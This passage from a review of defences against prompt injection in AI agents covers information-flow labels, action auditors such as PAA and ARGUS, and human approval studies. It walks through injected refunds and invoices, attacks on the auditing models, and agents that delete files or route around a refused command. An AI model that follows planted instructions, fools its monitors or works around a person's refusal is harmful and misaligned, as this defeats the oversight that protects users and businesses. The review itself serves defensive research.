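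A central coordinator raised the share because it picked up the label of everything it forwarded. With five agents and four sensitive calls per task, the share was about five percentage points higher than with direct connections. Using more agents lowered the share, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. But no arrangement stopped labels from spreading, and connecting all agents directly would create many more handoffs to monitor. Gregory and colleagues conclude that a practical system also needs a safe way to remove labels.

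### Clearing a label

Declassification removes a secrecy label, and endorsement marks untrusted data as trusted. A person can do either. In the system Kolluri and colleagues built, a user who receives an email containing ten tasks can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

Another option is to relax the rule for data that can carry very little information. FIDES can label an answer as a plain yes or no, and a rule may then let that answer affect a consequential action. Like other fixed fields, the answer cannot hold an injected instruction but may still be false. Costa and colleagues did not use this option in their tests.

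A program can also try to measure which inputs influenced the output. One method that Costa and colleagues describe finds the messages that affected a model's answer, then generates the answer again from those alone, so the new answer carries only their labels. *GIF* (2026) estimates how strongly small changes in each part of the input would affect the output. In one example it correctly found no flow from a private address that never reached the output, whereas a measure based on the model's attention assigned it 9 per cent. Such methods can keep an output from carrying the labels of text that didn't influence it, but they don't help with a refund that does depend on the customer's email.

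The most flexible option is to let a model decide whether to release an outgoing message. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes FlowSeal, which tracks every private record that could have influenced the message. A model then compares the message with those records before deciding. The records help it recognize paraphrases and coded references that a check of the message alone might miss. But this again relies on a model's judgement, which may be wrong and which an attacker may be able to influence.

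Dai and colleagues tested a similar risk by planting text aimed at the model that gathers SafeFlow's evidence. A false statement that the action was authorized worked best, raising attack success from 12.7 to 15.4 per cent. The increase is small, perhaps because the model could not release actions itself, but the researchers tried only three kinds of text.

### What a program decides and what a model decides

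All these systems combine fixed rules with models, but they give the models different amounts of influence over the final decision.

| System | Decided by a program | Decided by a model |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Which steps can run, how labels spread, whether a call meets the rules | What the plan contains, which values to extract from untrusted text |
| FIDES | What to hide, how labels spread, whether a call meets the rules | Which step to take next, how to process hidden text |
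| SafeFlow | How labels spread through the graph, whether to release an action | Some of the initial labels, the subtasks, the evidence for each step |
| FlowSeal | Which records could have influenced a message | Whether the message reveals them |

In CaMeL and FIDES, a model's mistake can make the task fail or produce a false value, but the model cannot remove a label. In SafeFlow, if a model misses a credential in the request, the program may have nothing to block. Dai and colleagues call this conditional determinism, meaning that the same labels, plan and evidence always lead to the same decision, but a model may produce different labels, plans or evidence on another run.

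People still have to write the rules, and how well they write them matters. Aljumaily and colleagues tested four rule-based checks against 33 variants of harmful tool calls, such as a permitted email with an extra recipient. A list of permitted tools let 27 through, simple checks on the arguments let 18 through, and more careful checks let 6 through. A check that tied each permission to the user's task and tracked confidential data let only one through.

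Even the strictest check could not detect false content in a permitted action. In a simulation where the model obeyed every injection, such content got through in 23.1 per cent of runs. The researchers rated the harm as low because they scored each action by the tool it used, and writing a file scored 3 out of 10. A false case note in the refund pipeline would get the same score, even if the next stage paid out £900 because of it.

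## Reviewing the pending action just before it takes effect

An auditor, a program or model that reviews each pending action, can check how a customer's email influenced a payment and whether the user's task justifies that influence. Blocking every payment influenced by a customer's email would stop legitimate refunds as well as fraudulent ones.

### What the auditor decides

In the version of this decision that Liu and colleagues define, the auditor receives three things:

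- the starting context, which includes the system's and user's instructions, any skills and memory loaded at the start, and the available tools and permissions
- the record so far, with every message, tool call and result in order, including those of agents to which the main agent has delegated work
- one pending action, complete with its arguments or content

The auditor must answer "pass" or "block" before the action has any effect. It doesn't receive the action's result or anything later, and nobody tells it whether an attack is under way.

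The reviewer should answer "block" only if planted text caused the proposed effect and that effect achieves or materially advances the attacker's aim. Planted text caused the effect if a run without the attack would not have proposed it, or would have proposed it with different details. Everything else should pass, including a message in which the agent mentions the planted text only to reject it.

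A filter at the entrance acts too early to judge a payment, and a review of the finished run comes too late to stop it. A single verdict on the whole run would also be too coarse, because an attacked run can include legitimate actions. In the attacked runs that Liu and colleagues collected, 471 of the 1,611 actions for review (29 per cent) should pass. The false refund, for example, came after two refunds that the shop did owe.

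### Comparing the action with a plan

One way to judge an action is to compare it with a plan that the attacker had no chance to influence. Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, do this in three steps:

1. An isolated planner, which receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions, lists the calls the task should need.
2. A program intercepts each call the agent proposes. It passes a call that is identical to a planned one and blocks a call to any tool that is not in the plan.
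3. If the tool is in the plan but the arguments differ, a model decides whether the difference is harmless (such as "lastweek" instead of "last_week") or changes the purpose of the call.

Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on the 1,054 cases of the InjecAgent benchmark, using DeepSeek-V3.2 for both the agent and the defence. They told the agent to obey any command in a tool's result, so that the model's own resistance would not hide weaknesses in the defence. PlanGuard reduced the attack success rate from 72.8 per cent to zero, with a false-block rate of 1.49 per cent. The third step matters for ordinary work because exact matching alone had a false-block rate of 27 per cent on one type of case and 38 per cent on the other.

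The perfect score is probably due in large part to the benchmark. InjecAgent has 17 tools for users' tasks and 62 for attacks, so most attacks would have to call a tool that the plan did not contain. An attacker who changed only the payee of a planned payment would instead have to get past the model in the third step.

That model has little information to work with if the user says "Pay the bill in the email", which is Gong and Deng's own example. The planner can predict a payment but not its amount or payee. The false refund presents the same problem. A planner asked to reconcile refunds would include the refund tool but could not specify which orders needed a refund, so the false one would look like a planned call with unfamiliar details.

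### Tasks without a fixed plan

In many benchmarks, few tasks require an agent to change its plan because of something it reads. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo do, compared with all 60 in their own benchmark. An agent might have to fetch a one-time login code from an email, for example, or follow a genuine instruction on a checkout page.

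They tested several defences that depend on an initial plan. These are the results with GPT-4o:

| Defence | What it fixes at the start | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| DRIFT | A plan, with a check on departures from it | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Tool Filter | Which tools the agent may use | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | The whole program | 0% | 0% |

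CaMeL's attack success rate of zero is not much of an achievement here, because it did not complete any tasks either.

*ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that, across three models, a plan made at the start matched the agent's actual run only 10 to 16 per cent of the time without an attack, and never during one. Predictions of just the next tool matched 59 to 72 per cent of the time without an attack and 54 to 70 per cent during one.

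ActGuard therefore has the agent name one to three tools it might use next, and treats the list as a reference, not a limit. If the agent then chooses some other tool, ActGuard looks for the passage that changed its course. For a passage *s*, a chosen tool *f* and an expected tool *g*, it calculates

Δ(*s*) = ln [P(*f* | all text) / P(*f* | text without *s*)] − ln [P(*g* | all text) / P(*g* | text without *s*)],

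where P is the probability that a model would choose the tool. (The full formula also adjusts for the length of the tools' names.) Suppose that removing a planted note would lower the probability of a payment from 60 to 10 per cent and raise the probability of the expected report from 20 to 60 per cent. The score would be 1.79 + 1.10 = 2.89. ActGuard sends any passage with a score above zero to another model, which decides whether it is an injection.

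An attacker may also change a tool's arguments without changing which tool the agent calls. So when the agent calls an expected tool, ActGuard searches for the passages the arguments came from. When the researchers removed this step, attack success on one set of tasks rose from 3 to 24.5 per cent.

### Tracing what supports an action

*VIGIL* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from the user's request but leaves the plan open. A model turns the request into an outline and a set of limits. For a travel booking, one limit might be that payments can go only to merchants. VIGIL rewrites tool descriptions to remove any commands and lets the agent explore several next steps without carrying them out. A model then checks each step against the limits and the request.

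Lin and colleagues tested VIGIL against 959 attacks hidden in tool descriptions, results and error messages. It reduced the attack success rate from 73.8 to 8.1 per cent with Qwen3-max and from 58.9 to 12.0 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers acknowledge that limits based only on the request may work poorly for open-ended tasks, because new goals can emerge from the data.

*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) allows retrieved text to justify an action if the text itself has support. It builds a graph of what influenced what during the run, and a model labels each passage benign or anomalous. Before a call that changes something, ARGUS traces every argument back to the passages behind it. If any of those passages is labelled anomalous, it checks whether the benign ones alone would support the argument. Finally, it compares the whole action with limits drawn from the user's request.

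Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill, and an attacker has added a note to the bill demanding payment of a "service charge" to another account. The extra transfer uses a permitted tool and looks like part of the task. ARGUS blocks it because nothing earlier in the record supports the charge.

Weng and colleagues tested ARGUS with GPT-4o-mini on 320 attacks against tasks that depend on retrieved information. The attack success rate fell from 28.8 to 3.8 per cent, while the share of unattacked tasks completed fell from 92.5 to 87.5 per cent. In one failure, a forged invoice listed the attacker's account as the only one to pay, so all the evidence was consistent but false. Tracing evidence within the run cannot expose such a forgery, and the agent would need a signed invoice or a separate record of the supplier's account to detect it.

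A different approach is to train a model for this review. *AgentDoG* (2026) introduced small models that judge whether an agent's run is safe and diagnose what went wrong. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, used only about 1,000 examples to train models of up to 8 billion parameters. These models assess the whole record of a run, not the support for each argument.

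### Path-Aligned Attribution and the third refund

Liu and colleagues propose Path-Aligned Attribution (PAA), which splits a pending action into elements and, for each one, tries to identify what supplied the value and what prompted the decision. It requires no special training because it combines an ordinary language model with a program that checks the model's citations and applies a fixed rule. The false refund of $3,612.59 shows how it works.

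In the first stage, the program lists every piece of text in the record as a source and marks all of them as within an attacker's reach except the system's instructions and the user's request. A model then identifies what the request asks for and which documents it tells the agent to rely on, quoting the request each time. The program rejects any quotation that does not appear in the request. In the refund case, this stage establishes that the user had chosen the payment record and certain control documents as sources.

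In the second stage, the model divides the pending refund into six elements that determine its effect. One is the claim that the earlier refund never arrived, for which both the value and the decision came from the planted note. The model also quotes the message in which the agent adopted this claim, which links the note to a payment made several steps later.

In the third stage, the program picks out every link between an element and a source that an attacker could reach. If there are none, the action passes. The refund has nine, and the model assesses each on four points:

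- whether the user's request justifies using the source in this way
- whether the source serves as data or steers the decision, for example by giving an instruction, an authorization or a misleading framing
- whether anything else in the record contradicts it
- whether it materially changes the action from what the request and its chosen sources support

The program blocks the action if a single link meets all the conditions. The quotation must be genuine, the use unjustified and the change material. The source must also either be contradicted or have steered the decision without the standing to do so. A fixed policy sets each source's standing:

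| Source | May authorize an action | May set a rule |
|---|---|---|
| System's instructions and user's request | Yes | Yes |
| Tool descriptions and skills | No | Yes |
| Sources the user told the agent to use | Conditionally | Conditionally |
| Other content, and the agent's own earlier output | No | No |

The model concluded that the note had framed the decision to pay, that the request did not justify this framing, and that the effect was material. It also found a contradiction, because the payment record still listed the order as refunded. PAA therefore blocked the refund. It had allowed the two earlier refunds in the same run, which used the same tool but matched the records the user had chosen.

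That entry is weak evidence, since a bounced refund would also leave it. The note's lack of authority to settle whether the shop owed money was enough on its own to justify the block.

### The test on 3,112 actions

To test auditors, Liu and colleagues paired each of their 479 attacks with an attack-free run of the same task. The runs contain 3,112 pending actions, of which 1,140 should be blocked and 1,972 should pass. They finalized these labels before running any auditor, using evidence the auditors did not receive, such as the attacker's plan and what happened afterwards. They did not also have independent reviewers label the actions.

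They ran PAA, VIGIL and ARGUS with both Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. AgentDoG 1.5 used its own model.

| Auditor and model | Recall, Claude Code | False-block rate, Claude Code | Recall, Codex | False-block rate, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAA, Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.1% | 6.0% | 86.0% | 7.7% |
| ARGUS, Claude Sonnet 5 | 44.1% | 32.5% | 47.3% | 15.8% |
| VIGIL, Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.4% | 14.1% | 30.7% | 22.6% |
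| PAA, GPT-5.5 | 88.9% | 21.9% | 67.9% | 14.0% |
| ARGUS, GPT-5.5 | 52.6% | 43.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| VIGIL, GPT-5.5 | 19.6% | 14.4% | 15.1% | 11.8% |
| AgentDoG 1.5 | 40.1% | 40.9% | 31.9% | 27.2% |

AgentDoG 1.5 did little better than chance, since it blocked legitimate actions about as often as attack-driven ones. Its input limit probably contributed, because the researchers had to cut text from the middle of 17 per cent of the Claude Code cases and 42 per cent of the Codex cases to make them fit.

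The table exaggerates PAA's lead over ARGUS and VIGIL. Those two auditors check only tool calls, but the benchmark also includes final messages to users, and the researchers counted every unchecked message as allowed. Messages make up 460 of the 1,140 actions that should be blocked, so neither auditor could have exceeded about 60 per cent recall. A comparison on tool calls alone is fairer. Each cell gives recall, then the false-block rate.

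| Model and runs | PAA | ARGUS | VIGIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 86.9% / 7.0% | 75.4% / 48.1% | 29.7% / 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Codex | 87.5% / 7.1% | 77.8% / 20.0% | 50.4% / 28.5% |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Code | 91.4% / 18.5% | 89.9% / 64.0% | 33.5% / 21.3% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 77.3% / 14.5% | 90.4% / 38.7% | 24.8% / 14.9% |

With Claude Sonnet 5, PAA still had higher recall and fewer false blocks than both rivals. With GPT-5.5 on the Codex runs, ARGUS caught more attack-driven calls than PAA but wrongly blocked more than twice as many legitimate ones. An organization worried mainly about missed attacks might prefer ARGUS in that case.

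The comparison has other weaknesses. Liu and colleagues designed both PAA and the benchmark, and they had to adapt the other auditors to it. They also did not test the obvious alternative of asking the same model once, without PAA's stages, whether to block the action. Some of PAA's advantage may therefore come from a capable model with a good prompt.

### Why reachability alone fails

Liu and colleagues had stored the model's judgements, so they could recalculate PAA's decisions with parts of the rule removed. The simplest rule they tried blocked an action whenever any of its elements depended on a source an attacker could reach. It caught at least 99 per cent of the attack-driven actions but also stopped 84 to 100 per cent of the actions that should have passed, because ordinary runs read the same files and tool replies.

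Other parts of the rule had smaller but still clear effects. Removing the requirement that a change be material raised recall by 3 to 11 percentage points, but it also raised the false-block rate by 9 to 11 points. Removing the search for contradictions lowered recall by 8 to 27 points. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that PAA may let an action through if an attacker disguises an instruction as ordinary data and nothing in the record contradicts it.

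PAA was worst at catching attacks on code reviews, where recall ranged from 33 to 78 per cent across the four combinations of model and agent. In 58 per cent of the misses, the model classified the attack's effect as immaterial. In another 35 per cent, it did not trace the effect back to its source. Typically, an attack had already corrupted a report, and PAA did not connect the final message with that report.

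Some of PAA's false blocks are less clearly mistakes. In the Codex runs with office documents, the user had told the agent not to create files, but a skill it had loaded required it to write one. With GPT-5.5, PAA blocked 86 of the 91 actions that should have passed, each time citing the user's ban. These count as false blocks because no attack had caused the conflict. Leaving out those 91 actions would lower the Codex false-block rate from 7.7 to 5.6 per cent with Claude Sonnet 5, and from 14.0 to 7.6 per cent with GPT-5.5. It would not improve the weak recall with GPT-5.5.

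### How often ordinary work stops

One false block can halt a whole task, so the false-block rate per action does not measure how often users would notice a problem. Liu and colleagues replayed the decisions in order and ended each run at the first block. In attack-free runs, they counted a disruption when PAA stopped an action partway through or withheld the finished result.

| Outcome with PAA | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.5 |
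|---|---|---|
| Attack-free runs interrupted partway | 5–7% | 11–16% |
| Attack-free runs with a final result withheld | 8–14% | 21–38% |
| Attacked runs first stopped at an attack-driven action | 88–89% | 66–90% |

The first row covers only runs in which the agent made a lasting change or acted on an outside system before delivering its result. These were nearly all the Codex runs but only 92 of the 240 Claude Code runs. The other auditors interrupted 21 to 63 per cent of such runs.

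Stopping an attack-driven action may be too late if an earlier one, such as a payment, has already gone through. With Claude Sonnet 5 on the Claude Code runs, PAA stopped 82 per cent of attacked runs at the first action it should have blocked. In another 6 per cent, it missed at least one such action before stopping a later one.

These figures come from replaying records of finished runs, so they don't measure live prevention. After a block, a real agent might complete the task properly or make the same payment another way. The replay also can't show what an attacker would do after learning how the auditor works.

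### Attacks on the auditor

An auditor can also fail for technical reasons, such as its model repeatedly returning output that the program cannot use. Liu and colleagues scored such cases as fail-open, meaning that the action goes through, whereas a fail-closed system would stop it. This happened in only 45 of PAA's 6,224 decisions, so it barely affected the results. But an attacker who learned how to trigger such failures could get past a fail-open check. For irreversible actions, failing closed looks like the better choice, since it would have added blocks in less than 1 per cent of these decisions.

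The auditor reads text the attacker wrote, a harder problem that Liu and colleagues did not measure. PAA's program can confirm that a quotation exists, but PAA relies on a model to judge what effect the quotation had.

Wang and colleagues tried a simple attack of this kind on ActGuard. They planted an instruction for the verifying model to ignore its rules and label the passage harmless, but this did not raise the attack success rate.

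Weng and colleagues gave attackers much more help. They showed the people who had written the original attacks ARGUS's prompts and rules, along with a record of how it had handled each attack, and had them rewrite each one. Overall attack success rose only from 3.8 to 5.9 per cent, but for attacks hidden in messages between agents it rose from 2.5 to 15 per cent, or from one success in 40 to six. Such messages often state what someone has already decided or approved, so a false claim of approval looks normal. This is a concern for pipelines, where each stage works from another stage's messages. Each rewrite also got only one scored attempt, so more persistent attackers might do better.

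An attacker might also use the auditor to obstruct legitimate work. When Wang and colleagues repeated the same planted text many times, attacks did not succeed more often, but the agent completed fewer tasks because the extra audits and retries used up its permitted attempts. Someone who could submit unlimited refund requests might slow down a shop's pipeline in the same way.

### After a block

Liu and colleagues leave open what should happen once an auditor blocks an action. The pipeline could stop, let the agent try again, or ask a person.

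Stopping the whole run denies the attacker another attempt, but it can leave work half done. In the refund case, two legitimate payments would already have gone out, and the shop would have no final report of them. Discarding only the false refund would let the agent write that report. But the planted note would still be in the agent's context, so the agent might repeat the false claim in the report or propose the refund again.

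Several of these systems let the agent try again. ARGUS returns a short hint, such as a reminder to verify the payee, while VIGIL goes back and looks for another way to complete the task. When Lin and colleagues removed the component that explores alternatives, the agent safely completed 9.1 per cent of attacked tasks, down from 27.5 per cent.

ActGuard also removes the planted passage before the agent tries again, up to twice per action. On AgentDyn with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this reduced the attack success rate from 51.1 to 2.1 per cent and raised the share of users' tasks completed during attacks from 35.4 to 47.5 per cent. The method depends on a good verifying model. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, about 31 per cent of the passages flagged as injections were harmless, and the agent completed only 24 per cent of tasks during attacks.

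Retries also give the auditor more chances to miss an attack. If it misses 14 per cent of attack-driven actions and each attempt is independent, an attack with three attempts has a 36 per cent chance of getting at least one through. In practice the attempts are not independent, since an auditor that recognizes a false claim once will probably recognize it again, but a strict limit on retries is still sensible. Weng and colleagues also warn that hints meant for the agent could help an attacker improve the planted text.

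Asking a person makes most sense when a wrong action would be irreversible and the record isn't enough to tell whether the action is right. In the refund case, an employee could ask the payment company whether the earlier refund had bounced. PAA's output would help, because it identifies the disputed claim, the note it came from and the payment entry that contradicts it. If the blocked action is only an edit to a draft, having the agent try again would usually take less effort than asking a person.

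## Asking a person to approve

A person can check facts that aren't in the record of the run, and may know what the user wants when the request is unclear. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that requests are often too vague to judge an agent's actions by. They add that no model can supply information that only the user has, such as how much risk the user will accept. Of the 21 production agent systems they examined in April 2026, 15 prompted for approval while the agent was running.

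Approval also makes someone answerable for the action if the system keeps a reliable record of who approved what. But it protects very little if the person isn't paying attention or can't tell from the request what will happen, or if the system runs a different action from the one they approved.

### One dangerous command per session

Before Anthropic made an automatic check the default in Claude Code, it tested whether people would catch a dangerous command when asked to approve it. The check is a classifier that reviews each tool call. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who worked with the agent in a test environment and approved or refused its commands. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous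 command in place of the real one. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. The classifier judged the same commands.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the commands and the classifier 89 per cent. Requiring both to approve a command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

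Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only part of the high approval rate, since most testers approved the command even after few prompts.

In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so approving them isn't necessarily careless. But a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off, and 62 per cent of users have at some point turned them off or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands.

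Anthropic was assessing its own product and published the study in the announcement that made the classifier the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an employee would. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this study.

The commands were not all injections, either. The study measured how people and the classifier respond to obvious danger, but an injected refund to a real customer might look normal. People and the classifier might both catch fewer actions of that kind. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

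### Approval fatigue

People who receive many requests may start approving them without reading, which is called approval fatigue. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what this does to a system that sends risky actions to a reviewer. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where ℓ is the number of requests so far and C is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th request, half of the dangerous actions at the 50th and a fifth from the 65th onwards.

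Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen because they were hard to judge. With C at 25, sending every action to the reviewer let 57 per cent of the dangerous ones through. Sending 64 per cent of the actions let 42 per cent of the dangerous ones through, because the reviewer was less tired when they arrived. Sending fewer raised that share again, because the system let more dangerous actions through without asking.

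Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from the assumed formula, so it is not evidence about real reviewers. The decline with repeated requests fits Anthropic's results, but the starting point looks far too optimistic because Turan assumes that a fresh reviewer never misses, whereas Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands early in their sessions.

Public reports of damage provide less controlled evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 reports of agents deleting, overwriting or leaking files. Failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, approval was automatic, often because the user had turned off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, some of which overlap with the 80, the prompt did not tell the user enough. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine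 but authorizes whatever the script contains.

Only 21 of the 290 reports involved prompt injection, and people rarely report approval prompts that worked. The counts therefore show how approval fails but don't measure how often.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of trust, because they may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. It suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. One practitioner refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. A refusal therefore needs to apply to the action's effect as well as the particular command.

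### Rules written in advance

People could avoid many approval prompts by deciding in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary, and seven went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass nobody had requested.

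One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to them, including all seven overreaching ones. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Group | Participants | Average prompts | Overreaching actions approved when prompted | Overreaching actions blocked overall |
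|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about every action | 34 | 18.0 | 40.3% | 60% |
| Model decides which to ask about | 44 | 10.0 | 46.1% | 54% |
| Own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 66.8% | 40% |

The rules reduced the number of prompts but blocked fewer overreaching actions. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions during the day. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

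For actions that read private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". Every such action was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without disrupting the task, but participants could not have known this when they wrote the rule. Participants in all three groups felt similarly in control, although the groups were not equally protected.

Yan first assigned people to the groups at random, then recruited more for the rules group alone. Among the 94 people assigned at random, the rules group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided on everything, so the extra recruits don't explain the gap. The difference in approvals at run time is harder to interpret, because people in the rules group received prompts only for actions they had marked "ask". No real money or data was at stake, and the assistant overreached without an attacker.

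In the second group, the model referred every overreaching action to participants, who still approved nearly half of them. This result matters for automatic auditors that refer doubtful actions to people.

### Approving exactly what runs

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) argues that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval and the approval covers exactly the action that runs. Similarly, European payment rules require the code that authorizes an online payment to be valid only for the amount and payee shown to the payer.

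Their system, Agent Step-Up (ASU), would handle a refund like this:

1. The agent sends the refund call to a gateway, a program on a separate machine that controls access to the payment service.
2. The gateway converts the call to a standard form, stores it and computes a digest, a short code that changes if any part of the call changes.
3. The employee's phone displays a card that the gateway has built from the stored call, listing the order, the amount and every recipient. Any explanation from the agent appears in a separate box marked as untrusted.
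4. If the employee approves, the phone signs the digest along with a number that makes the approval valid only once.
5. The gateway runs the stored call and rejects any altered version the agent sends.

This property, called effect binding, ensures that nothing can change between the check and the release of a staged action. Kodathala and colleagues proved it with Tamarin, a program for checking security protocols. The proof assumes, among other things, that the person decides from the card and not from the agent's explanation.

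In four of their tests, a compromised agent tried to do something the person had not approved. An approval that covered only the session failed every time, while ASU stopped every attempt. The researchers also audited ten existing agent frameworks and could measure whether approval was bound to a specific action in eight. In four of those eight, the action could change after approval. None of the ten produced a signed record that an outsider could verify, which weakens the case that approval makes someone accountable.

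Binding doesn't help if the person misunderstands the action, so the trusted card matters too. Kodathala and colleagues replayed 609 attacks from AgentDojo in which the agent's description did not match its call. A simulated approver compared what it was shown with the user's task. When it saw only the agent's description, 54 per cent of attacks succeeded, compared with 3 per cent when it saw the card.

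The result depended on the approver relying on the card. One simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever one appeared. For that approver, the card made no difference until the researchers removed the explanation, which reduced attack success from 54 to 5 per cent. Leaving the explanation out seems the safer default.

Language models also did better with the card when they acted as approvers. Fifteen recent models together refused 30 per cent of attacks when shown the agent's description and 98 per cent when shown the card. With the card, they also refused 16 per cent of harmless requests, mostly because the researchers had used placeholder text in place of message contents. Without those refusals, the figure would have been about 2 per cent.

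No people took part in these tests, so the results for the card don't show how often a busy employee would notice a wrong payee. The evidence for binding is still strong because binding depends on the gateway's design. Using a separate phone instead of a trusted display on the agent's own machine made no measurable difference, but no test involved an attacker who controlled that display.

### Showing what the action completes

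An accurate card may still leave out what makes an action wrong. For the false refund, it would list the order, the customer and the $3,612.59, but not the earlier refund or the note that had cast doubt on it.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. An injected instruction makes the agent copy individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look correct, but the problem is how the agent made the file.

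A complete log would contain this information, but the reviewer would have to find it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people miss small but consequential errors in a long display of an agent's steps. Hossain and colleagues therefore designed an approval screen with four features:

- the user's original restriction, word for word
- the exact action, taken from a trusted record and not from the agent's description
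- one statement of what the action and the earlier steps would do together
- links from that statement to the recorded events, with any gaps in the evidence marked

In the example, the reviewer would learn from the statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The statement doesn't label this as a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with the restriction.

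The researchers tested four screens with 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each. Every participant decided on six legitimate and six unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
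| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information, and the benefit of organizing it is less certain. After adjustment, the last screen led to 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than the full log, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on links across several steps, as it might in a long pipeline, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

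Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of the requests they saw were unsafe, and reviewers who rarely encounter an attack would probably be less alert.

The monitor that supplies the statement can also block actions by itself. It tracks which files came from which sources and rates each action as allowed, a violation or unknown. In tests with two small open models, blocking violations and unknowns reduced the share of attacked runs with an unauthorized effect from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent for one model and from 48.3 to 5.8 per cent for the other. With blocking, each model completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the monitor decide the clear cases and sending the unknowns to a person, along with a statement of what evidence is missing. A wrong or incomplete statement could still mislead that person,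 and the researchers have not yet tested whether reviewers would notice.

### Approving a plan or a set of changes

Asking once about a whole plan interrupts the user less often than asking about each action. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans, compared with 3 per cent of requests to approve a single action. They may be reading plans more carefully, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

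Interviews suggest that many people still read plans quickly. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or moving straight past them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work later or expected to inspect the result. Neither reason would justify approving an irreversible payment.

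Felder and colleagues then built Waypoint, which divides a coding agent's plan into sections with explicit assumptions, decisions and tests that the finished work must pass. The developer can comment on each section and check the agent's revision before authorizing it. In a comparison with the planning modes of Claude Code and Codex, 16 developers reported more control with Waypoint and made more changes to what the software should do and how to verify it. They also spent longer reviewing. The study did not include attacks, so it doesn't show whether they would have spotted a malicious step.

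Coding agents usually explore the project before writing a plan, so text planted in the project could influence the plan that the developer reviews.

Approving a plan also gives no protection if the agent can ignore it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a planner passes its plan to another component but nothing forces that component to follow it. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 runs by programming agents, which often departed from the plans they had been told to follow. A pipeline would therefore need a program that blocks steps outside the approved plan or returns them for a new decision.

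When an agent works on files, a person can instead review the finished changes before they take effect. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts or discards them. It asks for approval during the run only when the agent tries to access something sensitive, such as a file of login keys, because nobody can undo a disclosure. The prompt names the file, so the user doesn't have to work out what a command might do.

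The agent noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, and YoloFS held the changes in the other three for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed fewer user interactions than the ordinary system and had the same 99 per cent success rate. Holding changes for review this way works for files but not for a remote payment, which would need its own form of staging.

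### Limiting the number of requests

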